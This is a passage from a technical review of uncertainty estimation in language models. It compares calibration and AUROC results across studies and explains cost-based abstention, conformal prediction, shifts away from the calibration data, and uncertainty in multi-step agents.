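Calibration error can fall because a model's answers become more accurate, even if its language becomes no more cautious. When Qwen3-32B used extended reasoning, the ECE of its hedging score fell from 0.218 to 0.092, while its accuracy rose from 0.697 to 0.841. If the calibration errors were all overconfidence, its average confidence was about 0.915 without reasoning and 0.933 with it, so the drop in ECE came from the higher accuracy.

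Calibration also depends on the score used, so calling a model well or badly calibrated means little without naming the score. GPT-4.1 had an ECE of 0.176 for its stated numerical confidence, 0.166 for its hedging and 0.074 for its token probabilities.

MMLU-Pro covers many subjects, and all three scores separated right answers from wrong ones better in mathematics, biology, health and physics than in law, philosophy, history and psychology. The average AUROC for hedging was more than 10% higher in the first group. Tao and colleagues suggest that structured problems let models form more consistent estimates. A ranking of methods from one benchmark may therefore partly reflect that benchmark's mix of subjects.

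### Agreement on trivia, mathematics and code

Ou and colleagues used more varied tasks, testing 16 methods on direct answers to TriviaQA, GSM8K and HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with unit tests to check the solutions. They then repeated the experiment with step-by-step reasoning and five more methods. For direct answers, the agreement scores Deg and EigV came first in the overall ranking, which averages seven measures across four small models.

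The average hides large differences. The table gives AUROCs from their tests.

| Model and task | Sequence probability | Deg | Stated confidence | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, trivia, direct | 0.847 | 0.757 | 0.731 | 0.858 |
| Qwen3-4B, trivia, reasoning | 0.654 | 0.882 | 0.741 | 0.695 |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics, direct | 0.610 | 0.518 | 0.593 | 0.640 |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics, reasoning | 0.664 | 0.872 | 0.727 | 0.715 |
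| Qwen3-4B, code, direct | 0.475 | 0.483 | 0.658 | 0.636 |
| Qwen3-4B, code, reasoning | 0.424 | 0.449 | 0.544 | 0.547 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, trivia, direct | 0.597 | 0.836 | 0.518 | 0.487 |

When Qwen3-4B answered directly, P(True) beat Deg on all three tasks. When it reasoned first, Deg beat P(True) on trivia and mathematics. Ou and colleagues suggest that reasoning gives agreement methods more material to compare. Reasoning may also make sequence probability less informative, since a long explanation has many improbable words that don't affect the answer.

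How well each method works depends on the model as much as on the task. On direct trivia answers, sequence probability scored 0.09 higher than Deg for Qwen3-4B but 0.24 lower for Llama 3.2 3B. Llama's stated confidence and P(True) were both close to chance. Self-assessment evidently requires an ability that some small models lack, while comparing samples requires only that errors vary between samples.

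Deg did poorly on DeepSeek-V3's trivia answers, with an AUROC of 0.573, probably because the model repeated many of its errors in every sample. The overall ranking covers only the Qwen3 and Llama models, so it excludes this result.

An entailment model trained on ordinary sentences is poorly suited to judging whether two programs do the same thing. Correct programs for the same problem can look quite different, and changing one character can alter what a program does. The results on code are also imprecise, because with 164 problems each AUROC has a margin of error of about 0.05.

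Combining signals sometimes helped. BSDetector averages agreement between samples with the model's assessment of its answer, giving agreement most of the weight. For Qwen3-4B, it scored 0.930 on mathematics with reasoning and 0.757 on code without reasoning, both the highest of any method, but 0.453 on code with reasoning.

The methods may not all have scored the same answers. On GSM8K without reasoning, Qwen3-4B's sequence probability and stated confidence had similar AUROCs (0.610 and 0.593), but accuracy averaged over all levels of rejection was 6.1% for sequence probability and 31.0% for stated confidence. These accuracies should have been similar if both methods had ranked the same answers. The prompt that asked for a confidence evidently produced much better answers, so the two AUROCs are not strictly comparable.

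### A small model with the opposite result

*Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, published in October 2025, tested four approaches on Llama 3.2 3B. It used about 300 to 1,000 questions from each of four sets: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a supplied passage), TriviaQA and GSM8K. The table gives AUROCs.

| Question set | Stated number | Stated numbers from five samples | Agreement | Sequence probability | CoCoA |
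|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.646 | 0.636 | – | 0.673 | 0.687 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.573 | 0.746 | 0.758 | 0.836 | 0.844 |
| TriviaQA | 0.700 | 0.690 | 0.793 | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| GSM8K | 0.548 | 0.736 | – | 0.838 | 0.786 |

Both versions of stated confidence had lower AUROCs than every other method in the table on all four sets. On GSM8K, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8%, while its accuracy was 65.1%. Taking five samples helped there, mainly because the combined score also reflects how much the samples agree. The score is the total confidence of the samples that gave the majority answer, divided by the total confidence of all five. If three samples give 42 and two give something else, all with 99% confidence, the score is 2.97/4.95 = 0.6, which is the majority's share of the samples.

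The TriviaQA row conflicts with the results of Ou and colleagues. Both studies tested a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on TriviaQA, but sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.841 in one and 0.597 in the other. The AUROC for agreement varied much less, at 0.793 and 0.836. The gap for sequence probability is larger than most of the differences between methods in either study. Differences in the prompt, in which tokens counted towards the probability and in how answers were labelled could each contribute to this gap.

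CoCoA, which multiplies token-based uncertainty by disagreement with other samples, had the lowest ECE on SQuAD 2.0 (0.062) and GSM8K (0.081). These figures depend on how the researchers converted raw uncertainty into confidence. They set the lowest uncertainty in the test set to a confidence of 1 and the 98th percentile to 0, and scaled the values in between linearly. If the lowest value is 0 and the 98th percentile is 4, an answer with an uncertainty of 1 gets a confidence of 0.75. If harder questions raise the 98th percentile to 10, the same answer gets 0.9. Because an answer's confidence depends on the other answers in the test set, a low ECE on one test set is weak evidence of a low ECE on another.

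### Methods that use only text

Wang and Zhang compared 24 text-only methods on more recent models (Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini), using 500 questions from each of four sets. They had the models reason before answering by default, so that differences in the results would mostly reflect the scoring. GPT-5.1 judged whether answers to open-ended questions were right, which avoids penalising a correct answer for its wording.

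No method was best in every setting, but some types did well in many. On open-ended questions, methods did better when they compared several candidate answers, combined stated confidence over repeated samples, or used more than one kind of signal. On multiple-choice questions, the best methods used the listed options.

DiNCo, one of the combined methods, compares a model's confidence in an answer with its confidence in other candidates. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to Canberra as the capital of Australia, but also assigns 60% to Sydney when asked about it. The two cannot both be right, so DiNCo divides 0.9 by the total of 1.5 and gets 0.6. This step can reduce overconfidence, because a model that rates every plausible answer highly gets a low score for each. DiNCo then averages the result with the agreement between samples. If that agreement is 0.8, the final confidence is 0.7.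 The full method also adjusts for candidates that overlap in meaning.

Combining signals seems the most reliable choice when only text is available. But it requires choosing how to weight them, and a poor choice can make the method work well only on the task it was tuned on.

### How much each stage adds

Liang and colleagues asked how much information about correctness is available at each stage of the computation, regardless of the formula a researcher uses to extract it. Each stage discards some information. A hidden state is a sum of updates from the model's components, and the individual contributions can't be recovered from the sum. The final steps remove the hidden state's length and any constant added to all the logits. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 produce the same probabilities as logits of 12, 11 and 10. Grouping answers by meaning discards their wording.

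If two cases look identical at a later stage, nothing computed from that stage can separate them, even if one answer is right and the other wrong. An earlier stage might separate them, but the information lost between the stages matters only if it is related to correctness. For example, variation in wording within a single meaning was only weakly related to correctness, which supports grouping answers by meaning.

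Liang and colleagues measured the losses by training probes to predict whether a model's most probable answer was right. The first probe used features of the meanings of 20 sampled answers. They then added features of the token distribution, the hidden states and finally the component updates. The table gives AUROCs for the instruct versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

| Information available to the probe | Qwen, TriviaQA | Llama, TriviaQA | Qwen, PopQA | Qwen, MMLU |
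|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled meanings | 0.871 | 0.882 | 0.922 | 0.796 |
| … and token distribution | 0.884 | 0.894 | 0.929 | 0.803 |
| … and hidden states | 0.908 | 0.899 | 0.965 | 0.807 |
| … and component updates | 0.910 | 0.900 | 0.960 | 0.807 |

Each row includes the information from the rows above it, so the figure of 0.908 is for hidden states combined with sampling and token probabilities, not hidden states alone. On TriviaQA, the gain over sampled meanings was 0.037 for Qwen but only 0.017 for Llama. A developer who already takes 20 samples may not find such a small gain worth the trouble of reading hidden states. Someone who wants to avoid sampling would need a test with hidden states as the only input.

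The extra information in hidden states helped most with confident errors that the token distribution did not reveal. Liang and colleagues removed the questions on which Qwen was least confident, in steps, and measured the probes again each time. Every probe got worse as the easy-to-spot errors disappeared, but the gaps between the probes widened on open-ended questions.

There is only weak evidence that the hidden states contain information about correctness that the model cannot express in its output. The researchers split each hidden state into a part that strongly affects the token probabilities and a part that barely affects them. The second part predicted correctness well by itself, but adding it to the first improved the prediction very little, so most of its information was redundant.

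Standard uncertainty scores did no better than the probe at the same stage, and often did worse. Semantic entropy came close to the probe, so a simple formula captures most of the information in the sampled meanings. Mean token entropy captured less of the available information, since it gives every token equal weight, while a probe can learn which features predicted past errors. EigenScore, which measures how much the hidden states of sampled answers vary, fell to chance on MMLU because the sampled answers were letters that barely varied. Part of the gap exists because the probes used labelled answers and the standard scores did not.

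### How a test can pick the wrong winner

To compare these methods, researchers must label each answer as right or wrong. They use different rules, such as requiring an exact match with a reference answer or accepting any answer with the same meaning. Liang and colleagues, citing work by Santilli and colleagues and by Janiak and colleagues, point out that researchers often don't state their rule and then compare results as if they had all measured the same thing.

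Random labelling errors do limited harm. Let a be the share of answers labelled wrong that are really right, and b the share labelled right that are really wrong. If these errors have nothing to do with the uncertainty score, then

Measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b) · (true AUROC − 0.5)

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, a true AUROC of 0.9 becomes 0.78 and one of 0.7 becomes 0.64. Both methods score lower than they should, but their ranking stays the same.

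Labelling errors can change which method ranks first if they are correlated with a method's uncertainty score, and answer length can cause such a correlation. Some labelling rules count the words an answer shares with the reference. If the reference is "Canberra", the answer "The capital of Australia is Canberra" has five extra words, so its F1, a standard overlap score, is 2 · (1/6) / (1/6 + 1) = 0.29. A rule with a threshold of 0.3 would label this correct answer wrong. Sequence probability also tends to be lower for longer answers, so it would appear to have detected an error when the answer was correct.

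The effect can be large. In a set of ten one-word answers and ten full sentences, with eight right answers in each group, an uncertainty score based only on length has a true AUROC of 0.5, because right and wrong answers have the same mix of lengths. If the overlap rule labels all ten sentences wrong, there are 96 pairs of an answer labeled wrong and an answer labeled right. In 80 of them, the answer labeled wrong is a sentence and the other is one word, so a score that treats longer answers as more uncertain ranks them in the expected order. The other 16 are ties, which count as half, so the measured AUROC is (80 + 8)/96 = 0.92 instead of 0.5. A method that judged meaning and ignored length could easily score lower.

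Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because a program can check a letter exactly. But grouping answers by meaning adds nothing when the answers are letters, which is one reason the probes on MMLU differed by only 0.011 from the first stage to the last. Hedging language may have an advantage on such questions if the explanation gives a judge more to read than the letter does.

Lucky guesses also lower the highest possible AUROC. If a model knows the answers to half the questions on a four-option test and guesses the rest, it gets 62.5% right, including 12.5% by luck. A perfect detector of guessing would still give the lucky answers the same uncertainty as the wrong ones, so its AUROC would be 0.8 + 0.2/2 = 0.9. With ten options, it would be about 0.95. An AUROC of 0.85 may therefore be closer to the best possible result on one benchmark than on another.

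Missing answers create a further bias. Tao and colleagues dropped an average of 17% of responses because they could not extract an answer or a confidence, and for Qwen3-0.6B they dropped up to 5,000. A deployed system would have to handle those responses. If most of them are wrong, dropping them makes the model look more accurate and removes errors that a simple format check would have caught.

Shared software can remove some of these differences. LM-Polygraph, a framework from Vashurin and colleagues for benchmarking uncertainty methods, lets researchers run the same implementation of a score on different models. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* used it for sequence probability and CoCoA. But researchers still have to decide which prompt to use, how to label the answers and how to handle malformed ones, and a published AUROC depends on all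 of these choices.

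## Using a score to answer, abstain or defer

Even a score that ranks answers well needs a rule for acting on it. Suppose a wrong answer costs 10, passing the question to a person costs 1, and a right answer costs nothing. If the chance of error is e, answering has an expected cost of 10e, so the system should answer only when e is below 10%. In general,

Answer if e < (cost of deferring) / (cost of a wrong answer)

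This assumes that the person is always right. If the person is wrong 5% of the time, the expected loss from deferring is 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.5, and the threshold rises to 15%.

The rule requires calibrated confidence. Suppose a model's stated confidence is 95% for a group of answers, but only 80% of them are right. The system would accept them all at an expected loss of 2 each, twice the loss from deferring them. Temperature scaling or another correction fitted on labelled answers can reduce this overconfidence.

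In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) propose stating such a rule in benchmark instructions. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a mistake would lose t/(1 − t) points, so answering would raise the expected score only when confidence is above t. At t = 0.9, a mistake loses 9 points. Subtracting 1 from every score gives 0, −1 and −10, the same penalties as in the example. Most benchmarks give no credit for abstaining and no penalty for mistakes, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

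Liang and colleagues list other actions a system can take besides answering or deferring: revising an answer that the supplied documents may not support, asking the user to clarify, and reviewing the reasoning. Each action has its own penalty. If a clarifying question has a penalty of 0.2 and a referral has a penalty of 1, the question is worth asking at a lower chance of error than the referral, provided the reply would settle the matter.

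### Training a model to follow a stated target

A developer can instead state the required accuracy in the prompt and train the model to decide when to abstain. An earlier attempt by Wu and colleagues failed because the model's error rate hardly changed when the required accuracy did. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trace the failure to the training algorithm, which generates several responses to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

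Suppose half the responses are right and half are wrong. With a target of 0.5, the rewards are 1 and −1, which have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With a target of 0.9, the rewards are 1 and −9, which have an average of −4 and a standard deviation of 5. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives +1 and −1 in both cases, so the larger penalty has no effect. He and colleagues removed the division. They also gradually scaled down the rewards for high targets, because very large penalties made training unstable.

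As the target accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to about 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, which was still below the 90% target. The shortfall was largest on obscure facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, where the model was right only 4.75% of the time when it had to answer, accuracy averaged 38.1 percentage points below the target across ten targets. A model that was always wrong would average 45 points below. The model had no shortfall on grade-school arithmetic, so how far a user can trust the target depends on the subject.

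### Accuracy against the share answered

A score that only ranks answers, such as a feature distance, needs a threshold chosen on labelled examples. Suppose a developer sorts 100 labelled answers from least to most uncertain and considers accepting them 20 at a time. The table uses the same costs as before.

| Questions answered | Wrong answers | Accuracy among those answered | Error rate in the last 20 added | Total cost |
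|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | – | 100 |
| 20 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 80 |
| 40 | 1 | 97.5% | 5% | 70 |
| 60 | 4 | 93.3% | 15% | 80 |
| 80 | 10 | 87.5% | 30% | 120 |
| 100 | 20 | 80% | 50% | 200 |

An accuracy–coverage curve plots accuracy against coverage, the share of questions answered. Many papers plot the error rate instead and call the result a risk–coverage curve. The PRR summarises the same trade-off over all levels of rejection, while a working system uses only one point on the curve.

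Answering 40 questions gives the lowest total cost here, 70. If a developer instead limited the average error rate among accepted answers to 10%, the system would answer 60 questions and get only 4 wrong, but the total cost would rise to 80. The last 20 answers are wrong 15% of the time, so deferring them would cost less, yet the average over all 60 stays under the limit. A limit on the average error rate is therefore looser than the cost rule, which applies to each answer.

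Some scores cannot meet a strict error-rate target at any useful coverage. If semantic entropy is zero on 40% of questions, and 12% of those answers are wrong, no threshold can bring the error rate below 12% without rejecting everything. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, found that many of Qwen3-4B's answers to trivia questions, both right and wrong, had an entropy of zero, even though the score's overall AUROC was 0.844.

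The same problem made thresholds unreliable for Ministral 8B on biomedical questions. Phillips and colleagues chose thresholds that met strict error targets on labelled examples, but error rates on new questions were well above the targets. Combining entropy with a probe that predicts correctness from the model's hidden states for the prompt brought error rates much closer to the targets. The combination usually helped across three question sets and four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, but adding the probe to semantic entropy did not reliably help meet targets on the hardest set, medical exam questions.

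### Allowing for luck in the labelled examples

A threshold can also look safe because the labelled sample happened to contain few errors. In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, Dong and Shinnou (2026) therefore compute an upper confidence bound on the error rate at each threshold. They choose the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping this bound below the target.

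In the example, 4 of 60 accepted answers are wrong, an error rate of 6.7%. The exact binomial upper bound at 95% confidence is 14.6%, so this sample is not enough to show that the true error rate meets a 10% target. With 40 errors in 600 accepted answers, the observed rate is the same but the upper bound falls to 8.6%.

Dong and Shinnou tested the method using semantic entropy computed from ten samples per question. The table shows results on CommonsenseQA, averaged over 100 random splits into calibration and test questions.

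| Model | Error rate, all questions answered | Error rate among accepted, 10% target | Share answered, 10% target | Share answered, 5% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.168 | 0.092 | 0.865 | 0.661 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.212 | 0.092 | 0.766 | 0.572 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.271 | 0.090 | 0.608 | 0.391 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.347 | 0.071 | 0.132 | 0.041 |

All four models met the 10% error target on average, but Vicuna-13B did so by declining to answer 87% of the questions. With a 5% target, the method found no acceptable threshold for Vicuna-13B in 86 of the 100 splits, and the model's error rate averaged 5.5% in the other 14.

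The proof assumes a list of thresholds fixed in advance, with the permitted chance of failure divided among them. The experiments try every observed score as a threshold without that division, so the formal guarantee does not strictly apply to them. The guarantee also depends on how answers are labelled as right or wrong. On TriviaQA, Dong and Shinnou counted an answer as right if its sentence similarity to the reference was high enough, so a wrong answer with similar wording could be accepted.

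### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a score into a guarantee about a set of answers. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, describe the standard procedure for multiple-choice questions. The developer collects n labelled questions, called the calibration set, and gives each a score of one minus the probability that the model assigned to the right option. For a permitted error rate α, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where

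k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up

For a new question, the program returns every option whose score is no higher than the threshold. With 19 calibration questions and α = 0.1, k is 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest calibration score. If that score is 0.85, the program returns every option with a probability of at least 0.15. Probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04 give a set of two options, while 0.95, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01 give a set of one.

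The set contains the right option with probability at least 1 − α. If the new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, the score of its right option is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 18 of 20. This guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, though a poor model will need larger sets.

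A system could answer when the set contains one option and defer otherwise, but the 90% guarantee does not apply to those answers alone. Suppose 60 of 100 questions give one-option sets, 9 of which are wrong, and the other 40 give larger sets, of which one misses the right option. Overall coverage is 90%, yet 15% of the answers that users receive are wrong. (In conformal prediction, coverage means the share of sets that contain the right answer, not the share of questions answered.)

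Open-ended questions are harder, because nobody can list every acceptable wording. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, apply the quantile step to the uncertainty scores of the model's own answers. The threshold then fixes the share of questions that the system answers. To bound the accuracy of those answers, they use Bayes' rule:

P(right | answered) ≥ (1 − β) / (1 − α + 1/(n + 1)) · c/n

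Here 1 − α is the chosen share of questions to answer, c is the number of right answers in the calibration set, and 1 − β is a lower bound on the share of right answers that the threshold keeps. Suppose 600 of 999 calibration answers are right, the system answers half the questions, and it keeps 450 of the right answers. The bound is then about 0.90. The formula treats c/n, which is only an estimate, as the model's true accuracy, so a small calibration set can make the bound too optimistic.

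Xu and colleagues tested the procedure on six question sets with Gemma 3 4B. Their uncertainty score adjusts token probabilities using features of how hidden states change between layers. Its AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.86, compared with 0.53 to 0.71 for perplexity, which was not trained on labelled answers. On average, 75% of the answers the system gave were correct. A user who needs 90% would have to let the system answer fewer questions or find a better model, because a conformal procedure cannot improve how well the score ranks answers.

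### When new questions differ from the calibration set

Conformal prediction assumes that the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The assumption fails if the new questions come from a different source. A threshold set on easy questions may accept far too many wrong answers to hard ones.

Lin and colleagues measured the effect by calibrating on one subject of the MMLU benchmark and testing on another. They tested 16 open models on 17 subjects, which form 272 ordered pairs. The target coverage for the prediction sets was 90%. Every model's coverage fell well below 90% on some pairs, and several models had a median coverage below 90%.

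Their remedy gives more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones. They train a classifier on question embeddings to tell the two subjects apart. With equal numbers from each subject, a calibration question with an 80% predicted probability of belonging to the new subject gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and one with a 20% probability gets 0.25. They then set the threshold at a weighted quantile, with some extra weight that makes the sets larger when few calibration questions are relevant.

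Weighting raised median coverage for all 16 models and made the sets modestly larger. It requires a batch of unlabelled questions from the new source, and it works only if questions with similar embeddings have similar scores. If the model is worse on the new subject for reasons that the embeddings do not capture, weighting cannot correct the error rate.

Feedback during use can help with unforeseen changes. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) adjusts the abstention rule as partial feedback arrives. Under its guarantee, the error rate may exceed the target, but the allowed excess shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T after T questions. Halving it therefore takes about four times as many questions, and early users bear more of the risk.

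Even without any shift, a guarantee about the average error rate is little help in judging a single answer. Suppose a medical system answers 900 questions about common diseases with 5% errors and 100 about rare diseases with 55% errors. It makes 45 + 55 = 100 errors, or 10% overall, but most of its answers about rare diseases are wrong. A developer can set separate thresholds for groups known in advance, if each group has enough labelled examples.

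### Checking familiarity before confidence

A confidence threshold is reliable only for inputs like those used to set it, so a system can first measure the input's feature distance from those calibration inputs. If the distance is too large, the system defers. Otherwise the model answers, and the system applies the confidence threshold. The distance check can catch a new language or type of document before the model generates an answer, and the confidence check can catch a doubtful answer to an ordinary question. Neither will reliably catch a common falsehood that the model states with confidence.

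Whether the familiarity check saves money depends on how well the model handles unfamiliar questions. Suppose 900 of 1,000 questions are familiar. The familiarity check passes 95% of the familiar questions and 30% of the unfamiliar ones, and the confidence check accepts 80% of the questions it receives, familiar or not. The model gets 5% of the accepted familiar questions wrong. The table uses the original costs.

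| Error rate on accepted unfamiliar questions | Checks used | Answered | Wrong | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Confidence only | 800 | 68 | 880 |
| 40% | Both | 708 | 44 | 730 |
| 5% | Confidence only | 800 | 40 | 600 |
| 5% | Both | 708 | 35 | 646 |

If the model handles unfamiliar inputs well, the familiarity check mostly rejects good answers, as it would have with the news translations described earlier. A developer should label some of the rejected inputs to find out whether the model handles them well.

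Ren and colleagues scored summaries by adding their perplexity and distance ranks, but the sum doesn't show which of the two raised it. This matters because a doubtful answer needs a second opinion, while a run of unfamiliar inputs calls for new calibration data. Xu and colleagues also mix the two problems by using correctly answered questions as in-distribution examples and wrongly answered ones as out-of-distribution. Their alignment feature may therefore help predict errors, but it doesn't test whether an input is familiar.

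### Agents that act over many steps

An agent is a language model that takes a series of actions, such as searching a database, questioning a user or changing a booking. Small risks of error add up over a long task. If each of 20 steps has a 98% chance of being right and any mistake ruins the result, the task succeeds 67% of the time. For a 90% chance of success, each step would need about a 99.5% chance of being right.

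Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, write the total uncertainty of a task as a sum:

U(task) = U(start) + Σ [U(actionᵢ) + U(observationᵢ)]

Each term depends on what happened before it. An observation is a user's reply or a tool's output. If U is entropy, no term can be negative, so the total can never fall as the task goes on. But new information can make the agent's next decision safer. Suppose a customer with four bookings asks an agent to cancel "my flight". If all four are equally likely, the entropy over which booking to cancel is log 4 = 1.39. Asking for the date may reduce this entropy to zero, but the sum still adds the uncertainty of the question and of the reply.

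Oh and colleagues propose reducing the uncertainty score by the information gained whenever an action seeks information from a user or tool and is consistent with the evidence so far. Other actions would still increase the score. The method is a prototype, and their experiments test only existing scores.

Those experiments used τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. There were 114 retail tasks, such as returning an order, and 114 telecom tasks, such as repairing a phone's data connection. The agents were GPT-4.1 and the open-weight model Kimi-K2.5. Another copy of Kimi-K2.5 played the customer. Oh and colleagues averaged each score over the whole task and tested whether the average predicted failure. The table gives the AUROCs.

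| Agent and domain | Success rate | Token probability | Token entropy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 0.509 | 0.597 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 0.517 | 0.624 | 0.611 | 0.685 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 0.447 | 0.469 | 0.468 | 0.523 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 0.965 | 0.645 | 0.664 | 0.580 |

Only GPT-4.1's telecom scores had a statistically significant correlation with the outcome. With about 57 successes and 57 failures, chance could move an AUROC by about 0.1 in either direction. Kimi-K2.5 failed only four telecom tasks, so its figures there are very unreliable. Even allowing for this uncertainty, the results are much weaker than those for the same kinds of score on single questions.

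In the telecom tasks, average uncertainty fell more sharply towards the end of failed attempts than of successful ones, so a fall in uncertainty did not indicate success. This pattern may arise because an agent can become more certain by reasoning alone, without asking the customer for the fact it needs. Oh and colleagues note that such attempts often look more confident than ones in which the agent asks, although asking tends to give better results.

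An agent's token probabilities are also a poor measure of how predictable the customer is. The agent assigned markedly different probabilities to the customer's messages than the model that wrote them did. Using a separate model to predict the messages reduced the gap in many cases.

The cost rule still applies to agents, but it is best applied just before an action that is hard to undo. An unnecessary order lookup does little harm, while cancelling the wrong order may do a lot, so the agent should confirm a cancellation with the customer even when the chance of error is low enough to be acceptable for a lookup. Setting that threshold requires labels for individual steps, and only 4 of the 44 agent benchmarks that Oh and colleagues surveyed provide labels for every turn. A developer with labels only for whole tasks can still calibrate a task-level score, treating each task as one example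 because its steps depend on one another. That score can help decide which finished tasks to review, but by then the agent may already have cancelled the wrong order.
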